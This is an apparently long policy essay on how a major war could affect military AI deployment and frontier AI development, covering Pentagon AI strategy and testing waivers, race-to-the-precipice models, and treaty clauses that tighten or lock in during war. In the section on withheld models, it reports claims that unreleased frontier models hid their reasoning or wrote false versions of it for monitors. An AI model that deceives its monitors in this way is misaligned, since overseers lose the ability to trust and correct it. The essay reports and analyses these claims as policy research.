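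The office's acting director was more positive in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. Both accounts could be true, since the armed services run most tests themselves and the office checks their plans and results. The auditors documented that the office had lost people who do that checking, for bombers and ships as much as for AI, but they did not identify an AI weapon that reached troops untested.

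### "As if we were at war"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026). He wrote that officials "must approach risk tradeoffs" and other subjective questions "as if we were at war", and told them to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he was telling officials to field systems that may not do quite what their users want.

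Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves at most a month to test each one. He also ordered monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI. The strategy includes other measures of how much AI is used and how it affects missions, but none of how often a system fails.

The memorandum also calls for removing "blockers" in a list of areas that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw testing rules as part of the problem, though he may have meant only obstacles that hold up tests. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one set by the department and not by Congress. The board cannot waive the test office's approval before full production, which is required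 by law, but it seems able to waive the department's own testing rules.

One of the strategy's seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The wider argument depends on a link between frontier models and weapons, which now exists in policy and, if the reports about Claude in Iran are right, in practice. So far, the models advise people about targets, which is still some way from firing weapons by themselves.

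### The waiver in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. At the second review, they must confirm that tests have covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it acts in unintended ways. Weapons that attack only targets selected by a human are exempt, so Ukraine's self-steering drones would not need review. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks are also exempt.

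The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase, and the United States does not have to be at war for the waiver to apply. But the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, which requires rigorous and realistic tests of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If A's general were American, he could ask to skip the review but would still formally have to finish the remaining four months of tests. Without the review, though, no senior official would have to confirm that the tests took place.

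Congress has made it harder to use the waiver quietly. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), though Congress does not have to approve it. Earlier laws require notice within 30 days of any change to the directive, and a yearly report until 2029 on which autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The waiver notice requirement may also have a gap. The directive's testing rules are not statutory, so the Barrier Removal Board could try to waive them under its own authority, and it is unclear whether that would count as a waiver "under" the directive. A Senate bill would close part of the gap by putting some of the testing rules into law, but NOTUS reported in June that the full Senate had not yet taken it up.

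In the same month, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to provide frontier models "without delay", but it also calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods within 120 days and a national test range for military and intelligence uses of AI. The revised directive was due in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, though it may have issued it without announcing it. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the revision will widen, narrow or keep the waiver.

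### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also required that, within 180 days, all new contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", which would stop companies from adding their own restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The dispute became public in February 2026 and led to a legal battle.

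NSPM-11 then required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies also include preventing suppliers from disabling AI that troops depend on. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers mostly took the order as a response to Anthropic.

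The government argues that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to use a lawful weapon, and that a supplier answers to neither voters nor the chain of command. But the supplier knows the model best, and may be the only party outside the military that can refuse a use it considers unsafe. Requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" takes away their ability to refuse without requiring testing instead, even though a system that is lawful to use can still make mistakes that more testing would have found.

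### Russia and China

There is much less evidence about the other large military powers. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as able to find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats it as an example of a truly autonomous weapon. The Ukrainian description comes from Russia's enemy and doesn't cover how Russia tested the drone.

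China has not fought a war in this period. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list a Chinese command model called ChatBIT, a large aircraft that releases swarms of drones, and a robotic patrol ship. Public sources up to 2024 show all three only at the demonstration stage. Neither government publishes anything like the American auditors' reports or has to notify a critical legislature of waivers. The American record looks worse partly because so much of it is public. NSPM-11 asserts that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. That may be true, but the memorandum gives no evidence.

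### Don't armies want reliable weapons anyway?

Michael Horowitz, who led the update of Directive 3000.09 under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Armies have strong reasons to do so, since a drone that attacks its own side or wanders off is useless to the soldiers who launched it. Some forces use less autonomy than their weapons allow. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril built its Altius drones to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

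But an army that wants reliable weapons may not be able to tell whether it has them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army War College, point out that AI often performs much worse when conditions differ from its training, sometimes when a human would consider the difference trivial. Software trained to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, and since engineers cannot easily see how it reaches its answers, they may not discover the problem until it is in use. Soldiers also tend to trust such software too much. These problems make peacetime testing more important. Testing takes months, which an army at war may not have even if it wants reliable weapons.

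That interest is also weaker for some faults than for others. Commanders will quickly hear about a drone that misses tanks. If Lavender wrongly marked one person in ten, most of the harm fell on people in Gaza, and the officers who used it could still see the campaign as a success.

### Wartime rules without a major war

The United States was not fighting a major war when Hegseth told officials to act as if it were. It had just carried out a raid in Venezuela, and the war with Iran had not yet begun. He cited a race in military AI that he expected to last "for the foreseeable future".

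Other countries' wars have had a similar effect. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and field drones and robots for all the armed services, and presented it as a lesson from Ukraine (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must still approve the command. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to start work by October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

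Hegseth has also ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons, partly because unknown drones keep appearing over American bases. Officials must now record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), which puts pressure on anyone who wants another month of tests. But some of the time saved does not come from testing. One planned change would cut the time for permission to connect a system to military networks from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already passed their tests (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

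Hegseth's phrase "as if we were at war" gives the second premise some support. It could serve as an instruction only because everyone in the Pentagon would understand it to mean accepting more risk. But it also suggests that a government can adopt wartime standards whenever it feels threatened enough. A flat limit on testing would have applied to the January strategy and to the cuts at the test office, while a tightening clause that depended on armed conflict between major powers would not have.

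Ukraine, though fighting for its survival, set a time limit on at least some of its exceptions. Its defence ministry suspended a number of rules on drone flights and maintenance until three months after martial law ends, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. Hegseth's strategy has no end date and does not depend on a war, so a peace agreement would not bring the old standards back.

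## Would a major war speed up the most capable AI or slow it down?

The software that steers a Ukrainian drone is tiny compared with a frontier model, and war may affect the two differently. War could change how fast researchers improve frontier models, whether companies release models they have already built, and how much care they take. These effects could differ in direction. If China blockaded Taiwan, American companies might train new models more slowly for lack of chips while the Pentagon demanded immediate use of the models they already had.

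### Money, priority and secrecy

War can bring in large sums of state money, as it did for the atomic bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. The same share of today's economy would be about $120 billion. But frontier AI already attracts private money on that scale. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States (Associated Press, *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*, 2026). That is at least seven times what the whole Manhattan Project cost in 2025 dollars, though TSMC will spend it over many years. No private investor would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942, so state money made a bigger difference then than it probably would now.

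Legal priority might matter more. The US Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before any others. It also lets the president allocate materials and facilities. A government could use these powers to give one developer first claim on new chips, or to pool several companies' chips for a training run too large for any one of them. But the government might not favour frontier research, since its army may prefer to use the chips to run existing models.

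Secrecy probably slows research overall, because scientists can no longer learn from one another's results. It would hurt rivals most if they had been relying on published papers and downloadable models. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would require states to work fast and in secret, without public input, and would push them to build it before they could adequately control it.

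### Models that companies hold back

Training a new model takes months, but a company can hand over a finished one in a day. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer think anyone can release these models safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in the companies' tests. They said some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want the companies to stop training new ones.

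The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" is imprecise. But the companies' replies did not contradict the main point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

War would put pressure on these decisions. A government could ask a company for a private copy of an unreleased model for its armed forces or intelligence agencies. The 30-day deadline in Hegseth's January strategy runs from a model's public release, so it does not cover a model that a company never releases. In a major war, officials would have an obvious reason to extend the requirement to unreleased models.

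It is less clear that the government could force a company to supply a model it is withholding. The Defense Production Act works best for goods that a company already sells. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, so a company withholding a model would have an argument for refusing. But the government can apply pressure in other ways, such as labelling a company a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic. And not every company would refuse. An executive who withholds a model in peacetime because it might cause a disaster may decide differently once soldiers are dying and the enemy appears to have a similar model.

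However, the army might not want a model that deceives the people monitoring it, because such a model also endangers its user. A careful general would keep it away from anything important. The risk is greatest for uses where the model performs very well in the first weeks, such as finding weaknesses in enemy computer networks, but where a failure of control might not show until later.

### Chips from Taiwan

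Loss of Taiwanese chips is the main reason to expect a war to slow frontier AI. TSMC's factories in Arizona are growing, but they are still a small part of the company's production. SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the New York Times, gives estimates from Handel Jones, who runs a market research firm that follows the chip industry:

| | Arizona | Taiwan |
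|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | About 30,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Most advanced process in use | 4 nanometres | 2 nanometres |

A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into many chips. A smaller number of nanometres means a more advanced process. Jones puts Arizona's share of TSMC's supply at only 10 to 12 percent. Even that share depends on Taiwan, because chips made in Arizona still go there for packaging, which turns a bare piece of silicon into a usable component. TSMC plans to build a packaging plant in Arizona.

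TSMC was due to start installing equipment in its second Arizona factory in the last quarter of 2026 and in its third in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second should open by the third quarter of 2027 with a 3-nanometre process, but Taiwan expects to be making 1.6-nanometre chips by then. Taiwanese rules require overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind.

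If a war cut off chip supplies from Taiwan, companies could still use the chips they already own. Suppose a developer doubles its stock every year and a war stops deliveries for twelve months. It ends the year with as many chips as it started with, which is half what it had planned. Its researchers can also keep improving their algorithms. So a short war might hardly slow research, while a long one could slow it a great deal, especially if fighting destroyed the factories. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much gloomier forecast that the world's output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

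Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* suggests that the United States might lose more than China in a war over Taiwan. Nvidia's latest AI platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, and OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first chip. China seems to assume that it will have to manage without Taiwanese factories, and its regulators are considering a ban on Chinese companies using foreign ones. The forum post argues that the United States could still keep much of its lead, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. The United States would also start with a larger stock of chips. The outcome depends on how quickly each country can expand production at home, and the post describes its own thoughts as mostly speculation.

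### Power, trade and people

A war would threaten other supplies too. Large training runs need a lot of electricity for months. If fuel ran short or an enemy damaged the grid, a government would have to choose between data centres, arms factories and homes. Taiwan aside, chipmaking still depends on trade between distant countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. States can also restrict trade without fighting. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare suggests that Beijing might look for ways to slow American AI if it thought a breakthrough was near.

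Researchers may be even harder to replace than chips. A government could move AI engineers from general research to urgent military jobs, such as defending networks or adapting drone software. Many researchers at American AI companies were born in China, and if the two countries went to war, officials might exclude them from secret work. Losing these people would slow the most advanced projects even if every data centre stayed open.

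The effect depends on where the war is fought. When the United States fought Iran in 2026, it used a model that Anthropic had already built, and Taiwan's chip factories were far from the fighting. A regional war like that gives armies a reason to ask for better models but has little effect on the pace of research. A blockade of Taiwan could cause a chip shortage that slows research worldwide, even if American and Chinese forces never fired at each other. A direct war between the United States and China would probably bring both a chip shortage and the strongest pressure to deploy whatever models were available.

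### A model of how much care racers take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the third effect, the amount of care, mathematically. In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

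The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* stands for enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and no more than a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams, neither of which knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

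*s* = μ/(2*e*), or 1 if that is smaller.

Suppose μ is 0.8. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If war raises enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, at which its rival gains nothing by overtaking. With a lead of 0.3, this gives a 40 percent chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5 and 70 percent at an enmity of 1. The averages over all possible leads, again with μ at 0.8, are as follows:

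| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team knows any capabilities | 20% | 60% |
| Both teams know both capabilities | 49% | 73% |

The formula for the leader shows how war could slow AI down and still make it more dangerous. A blockade of Taiwan, for example, might hurt the leading country more than its rival, cutting its lead from 0.3 to 0.15 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level would then drop from 0.6 to 0.15, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 85 percent, even if both countries were training new models more slowly than before. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between states on this scale.

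### Would wartime secrecy help?

In this model, ignorance is safest, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect of secrecy depends on how much luck affects who wins. They kept the same choice between safety and performance, but let the team with the lower score win sometimes. How often this happens depends on a number they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a team that scores 0.1 higher than its rival has about a 65 percent chance of winning, and at 50 its chance is more than 99 percent.

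More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety is more likely to bring victory. Decisiveness also changes what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, but states that learn they are nearly level may cut safety drastically to get ahead. When Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. They expect races to become more decisive as research advances and the remaining steps become clearer. If that is right, wartime secrecy would increase the danger early in a race and might reduce it near the end.

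The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. In a war, each side would find it even harder to check what the other's AI laboratories could do.

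Higher enmity never makes anyone more careful in these models, or in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that learn over time and can wait until they understand a technology better. In that model, the greatest danger comes from a bitter rival that is slightly behind. It can win only by taking a chance, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues instead find that the most dangerous race is a close one between teams that know each other's capabilities. A war that narrowed the gap between the United States and China could therefore make either country more careful or less, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

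### What the race models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, take each side's capability as given, so a government in their models cannot speed up its programme with emergency funding or lose ground because chips stop arriving. The models determine who wins and can show why war might make each side less careful, but they do not estimate how many months sooner or later a powerful AI would arrive.

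They also treat a company and its government as a single player. But in the reporting on withheld models, staff want to stop, executives may not, and the government has its own aims. A war could shift the balance of power between these groups without changing what any of them believes about the risk.

In both models, more safety always means lower performance. That assumption is plausible when a team must spend months on tests, but less so when the fault being fixed makes the AI worse at its job. Neither model allows enmity above 1, which would mean that a team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out. A government facing defeat and occupation might have that preference, in which case the models understate the danger.

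### Is the race already too fast for war to matter?

One objection is that war would add very little because peacetime competition is already so intense. Trump treats AI as a race with China, and investors are paying for as many chips as factories can deliver. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. If peacetime enmity is already 0.9 in the race model, raising it to 1 increases the chance of disaster only from 56 to 60 percent when neither team knows its own or the other's capabilities.

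This objection is strong when applied to the pace of research. Chips are in short supply, and a government cannot build a chip factory quickly, even in an emergency. TSMC bought its land in Arizona in 2020 and was still expanding output at the first factory there in July 2026. In a war, a government could move existing chips to one favoured project, which might speed that project up for a year or so. But a war that interrupted chip supplies from Taiwan would more likely slow research across the field than speed it up.

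The objection is much weaker for release decisions. A war can only bring out models that companies have held back, but OpenAI and Anthropic are holding some back, and using those requires no new factories. Running them for an army takes chips, but a government could take those from commercial customers or from training the next generation. A chip shortage might even encourage a government to use the withheld models, since a country that cannot train a better model has more reason to use the best one it has.

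Commercial pressure could also lead companies to release the same models in peacetime. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. But a company that releases a model too early for profit risks lawsuits and lost customers, while in a war it could say the government had asked for the release.

The first premise, that war speeds up AI development, is therefore doubtful for frontier research and more plausible for deployment. A treaty that lowered its limit on training runs once fighting started would restrict an activity that a war over Taiwan might already be slowing, and it would have no effect on models trained before the war.

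## Which treaty duties already begin or grow stricter when war starts?

States have agreed to many rules that begin or become stricter when fighting starts, most of which govern how armies use force. Treaties that limit which weapons a state may develop or own usually stay the same in war or let states suspend them. A clause that lowered an AI training cap during a war would therefore be unusual, though a few older rules resemble it.

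### Rules that begin with the fighting

The Geneva Conventions contain many of these rules. Article 35 of the First Convention bars attacks on vehicles carrying the wounded. Article 118 of the Third requires a state to send prisoners of war home without delay once active hostilities end.

The rules that matter most for targeting software are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, anyone planning an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must call the attack off if it turns out not to be. If Israeli officers did spend only 20 seconds on each name that Lavender marked, they may have broken this rule. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty to check targets as binding on every state.

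None of these rules limits what a state may build. State A could train its drone software with as much compute as it liked and own as many drones as it could afford, provided it did not use them to attack ambulances.

### Reviewing weapons before a war

Armies have to prepare for some wartime duties before war starts. Additional Protocol I requires states to teach soldiers the laws of war in peacetime (Article 83) and to have legal advisers available to commanders at all times (Article 82).

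Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the closest thing in existing law to a testing requirement for AI weapons. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

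Article 36 has no exemption for war or urgent need, so it is a flat rule. A's lawyers would have to review the drone software before A fielded it, and they could hardly ignore the trial in which the drones attacked a decoy ambulance. But the article sets no minimum amount of testing, and each state reviews its own weapons without having to publish the results. So the lawyers could approve the software after two months, perhaps on condition that troops keep the drones away from hospitals.

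The ICRC advises states to repeat the review when they modify a weapon. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a modification, which matters for firms that retrain their models often, as Ukraine's do.

### Closing the Turkish Straits

The Montreux Convention of 1936 is a clearer case of a rule that tightens in war. It governs the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles, the two straits through Turkey that connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (1936), the treatment of foreign warships depends on whether there is a war and whether Turkey is in it:

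| Situation | Rule for foreign warships |
|---|---|
| Peace (Articles 10–18) | They may pass after giving notice, within limits on type, number and tonnage |
| War in which Turkey is neutral (Article 19) | Belligerents' warships may not pass, except to return to base or, in some cases, to help a victim of aggression; peacetime rules apply to everyone else |
| War in which Turkey is fighting (Article 20) | Turkey decides |
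| Turkey believes war is about to reach it (Article 21) | Turkey decides, but must notify the other parties |

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Ukraine's ambassador asked Turkey to close the straits. The Turkish government at first called the invasion a "military operation". On 27 February Foreign Minister Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu declared it a "state of war", as The Moscow Times' *Turkey Says May Block Russian Warships* (2022) reported. He said the government had consulted "experts, soldiers, lawyers", according to TurDef's *Turkey will block some Russian warships from entering straits*.

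Article 19 does not specify who decides whether a war exists. Turkey supervises the passage of warships, so in practice it made the decision, within four days of Russia's invasion. Russia was still calling the invasion a "special military operation", but Turkey did not need Russia's agreement.

Turkey then barred Russian and Ukrainian warships from the straits unless they were returning to bases in the Black Sea. This probably kept out two Russian cruisers in the Mediterranean area, according to USNI News' *Turkey Closes Bosphorus, Dardanelles Straits to Warships* (2022). In April Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, a cruiser of the same class, and Russia could not lawfully send either of the two through the straits to replace it.

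The rule had less effect on ships that had moved early. Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College notes in the Lieber Institute's *Closing the Turkish Straits in Times of War* that Russia sent six landing ships and a submarine into the Black Sea in early February, officially for an exercise. This was lawful because the war had not yet started. A state could similarly avoid a wartime limit on AI training by finishing its training runs before it attacked.

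Turkey may also have gone further than the convention allows. On 28 February Çavuşoğlu warned all countries, not just the two at war, against sending warships through. Pedrozo argues that a ban on neutral warships would exceed Article 19. Turkey could defend it only under Article 21, by claiming to be in imminent danger of war, which would be hard to believe given its good relations with both sides. Article 21 originally required Turkey to end such measures if two-thirds of the League of Nations Council and a majority of the treaty's signatories thought them unjustified. The League dissolved in 1946, so that check no longer works as written.

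Montreux shows that a rule can tighten at the start of a real war and restrict a great power. But the state applying the rule was neutral and controlled the only sea route, advantages that an AI treaty might lack. The convention also tightens only for other countries' wars. If Turkey itself is fighting, Article 20 lets it decide which warships may pass.

### Sharing oil in an emergency

A treaty could also use a number as its trigger, which would avoid arguments about whether a war exists. The 1974 agreement on an International Energy Program does this for oil. Industrial countries signed it after the 1973 oil crisis and created the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it.

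Each member must hold emergency reserves, now equal to 90 days of net oil imports, and have plans ready to reduce consumption. If the group's supply falls by 7 percent of its normal consumption, every member must cut its own consumption by 7 percent, and the members share the available oil according to a formula. If the loss reaches 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent. A member may use reserves above the required level instead of cutting consumption.

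The IEA's staff determine whether the loss has occurred or is likely to occur. According to the IEA's official history, the duties then begin unless the member governments vote by a strong majority to stop them. A few reluctant governments therefore cannot block the system by refusing to agree that there is an emergency.

On paper this is an excellent model for a tightening clause, but governments have avoided using it. In 1979 Sweden formally asked the IEA to act, but the members found another solution. By the mid-1990s they still had not activated the sharing system. They had come to prefer measures they could agree on case by case, such as releasing oil from their reserves.

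The 2026 war with Iran was a much harder test. Oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz fell from about 20 million barrels a day to almost nothing, which the IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) describes as the largest supply disruption in the oil market's history. On 11 March the agency's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves, and they had released about 330 million by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The IEA also suggested ways to save fuel, such as lower speed limits and working from home, but did not require members to adopt them.

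So governments appear to have left the mandatory system unused again. They may not have reached the threshold, since about 80 percent of the oil that passed through the strait in 2025 went to Asia, much of it to countries outside the IEA. But even allies who all wanted enough oil chose to negotiate a response instead of relying on the automatic system. Two states at war would have much less reason to accept automatic cuts.

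### Rules that loosen in war

Other treaties let states do more in wartime. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government derogate from (temporarily set aside) some of its duties "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never set aside the bans on torture and slavery, and it may set aside the right to life only for deaths caused by lawful acts of war. After the 2022 invasion, Ukraine gave notice that it was limiting several rights, including those to private life and free assembly.

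The government makes the first decision, but the European Court of Human Rights can review it. In 2009 the court accepted that Britain had faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but ruled that its indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects was a disproportionate response.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave governments more freedom to suspend their duties. It capped the total tonnage of replacement battleships at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Under Article XXII, a party fighting a war which "in its opinion" affected its naval defence could suspend almost all its obligations until the fighting ended, provided it notified the others that the emergency required this. The others would then discuss temporary changes, and if they could not agree, any of them could suspend the treaty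 too. The text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States.

The last of the interwar naval treaties, signed in London in 1936, had a similar clause in Article 24. Britain used it to suspend all its obligations on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany, in a note that the US Department of State (1939) acknowledged. France followed a week later. Secretary of State Cordell Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)* that Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India had also suspended theirs.

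On 2 October, less than a month into the war, the United States also suspended its obligations, including the limit on the size of each warship, even though it was still neutral. Hull (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, gave the other countries' suspensions as the reason.

This was a reasonable decision for Britain. Germany was not a party to the treaty, so Britain would have been restricting its own ships while its enemy built whatever it wanted. An AI treaty that left out a major power would face the same problem.

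### Using force and owning weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep making and storing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Its members promise not to do any of this "under any circumstances", so it is a flat limit that applies equally in peace and war.

Naval law shows the same division. According to the preamble of the 1936 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, an earlier treaty from 1930 was about to expire "save for Part IV", which restricted how submarines could attack merchant ships. Governments let the limits on their fleets lapse but kept the rule on how to use submarines, though this does not show how well they obeyed it.

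A rule about prisoners or ambulances is useless unless it applies in war, and a belligerent can usually follow it without losing. A limit on weapons could decide who wins, so states want either a way out of it or a ban that also binds their enemies at all times. Some weapons treaties keep a state from leaving during a war, but this preserves the existing limit without making it stricter.

Article XVII of the Washington treaty is an exception. It barred a party at war from using any warship that its shipyards were building for another country, or had built but not delivered. Britain had used two such battleships, built for the Ottoman Empire, after taking them over in 1914. The article applied only in war, and Article XXII did not allow states to suspend it. A similar rule for AI might stop a country at war from seizing chips that its factories had made for foreign customers. But the treaty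 expired at the end of 1936, before the article was tested in a major naval war, and the new London treaty had no equivalent.

The law of neutrality also restricts the supply of weapons once a war begins. Article 6 of the Thirteenth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids a neutral government to supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or other war material, but Article 7 does not require it to stop private companies from exporting them. If an AI treaty followed that model, a neutral government could not supply a belligerent with chips from its own stock, but its chipmakers could still sell them.

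The United Nations Security Council can close that gap for a particular war by imposing an arms embargo. In September 1991 it banned all deliveries of weapons to Yugoslavia, where fighting had broken out. The ban applied to every side, but when the war spread to Bosnia the next year, it favoured the Bosnian Serb forces, which had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. The Bosnian government had few heavy weapons and could not legally buy more. A wartime ban on new AI chips would similarly favour whichever side had bought more of them before the war.

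These exceptions restrict a belligerent from obtaining certain things from other countries or taking what those countries have ordered, but leave it free to develop and build its own weapons. A treaty that tightened AI training limits in wartime would go further by requiring a state to slow its own research while fighting. Rules on using autonomous weapons would have much better precedents. If A and B agreed not to let drones choose targets in cities during a war, they would be adding to a long list of restrictions on how armies fight.

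## Can a treaty stop a state from leaving once it is at war?

Britain suspended the 1936 naval treaty on the day it declared war on Germany, as the treaty allowed. Some later treaties prevent this with a withdrawal lock, a term that keeps a state bound until its armed conflict ends, even if it has given notice to leave. A government therefore cannot lawfully leave when it is most likely to want to.

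| Treaty | Notice | Effect of war on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | 1 year | A state that gives notice during a conflict stays bound "until peace has been concluded" and protected people have gone home |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980), Article 9 | 1 year | A state at war when the year ends stays bound at least "until the end of the armed conflict or occupation" |
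| Ottawa landmine convention (1997), Article 20 | 6 months | If the state is at war when the six months end, "the withdrawal shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict" |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), Article 20 | 6 months | Same rule as the Ottawa convention |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 17 | 12 months | A state at war when the 12 months end stays bound "until it is no longer party to an armed conflict" |

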